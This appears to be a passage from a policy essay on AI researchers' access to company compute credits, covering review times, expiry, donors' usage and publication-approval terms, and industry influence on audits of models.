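Some companies can provide computing much faster than a university can buy it. Thinking Machines Lab aims to answer applications for its general research grants within about a week, and Anthropic reviews most applications for its science plan within seven working days. Once Google accepts a researcher for its TPU programme, the chips are ready within minutes, according to Google's *FAQ*. But Google takes six to eight weeks to review applications for ordinary cloud credits. OpenAI reviews requests for API credits once a quarter and may need another four weeks to deliver them, so an applicant who just misses a review could wait four months.

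Renting also gives researchers newer chips than most campuses own. Modal advertises B200s and H100s that customers can use without first requesting a quota. A university that bought A100s in 2022 may still be using them in 2027, while a researcher with credits can switch to a newer chip as soon as the cloud company installs it. The company also handles cooling and broken cards. Researchers still have to install the model and keep it running, unless they use a service such as Tinker.

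These are the companies' own descriptions, and no independent study has compared how long researchers wait for credits and for national machines.

### Expiry and the donor's terms

Credits suit a single project better than a research programme. The typical foundation-model project takes about four months, so a year is usually long enough to run the main experiments. It may not be long enough to repeat them if reviewers ask for changes, and neither Google nor OpenAI lets faculty renew the basic award. Anthropic requires a payment method at sign-up, and its free seats renew automatically at the current price after a year unless the group cancels.

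Donors also influence how researchers use the credits. Anthropic doesn't exempt participants in AI for Science from its usage policy, even when their research involves deliberately trying to defeat a model's safeguards, so it may restrict their accounts for doing that research. For now, it also limits biologists and chemists to its Opus models because of the risk of misuse. That is a reasonable precaution, but a researcher running an open model on rented GPUs doesn't need the developer's permission for each experiment.

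The most worrying condition is in Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants, which require recipients to send the company any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and to wait for written approval before publishing. Since the grant consists of credits for the company's own service, this probably covers nearly every resulting paper. The company also releases open-weight models, called Inkling, so it could decide whether an unfavourable audit of its own model is published. There is no public evidence that it has blocked a paper, and it encourages recipients to publish, but a university should ask for this clause to be removed.

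*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company. Trişović and Sivaloganathan, who study how funding shapes the use of AI in science, themselves disclose funding from Microsoft and research credits from OpenAI.

It is harder to show that such support changes findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that company-funded papers are more insular in their citations and tend to cite recent work, but this could reflect which groups and topics companies choose to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that industry influence is unusually dangerous in technology research because the same companies fund the work and control the data it needs. Open weights reduce that control, since a developer cannot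 withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded.

They also let researchers choose a donor with less at stake. A team auditing Kimi K3 on Google credits depends on a competitor of the model's developer, and it can move the experiment to AWS if Google objects. A team auditing Claude on Anthropic credits depends on the model's own developer and cannot move the experiment, because the weights are not available elsewhere.
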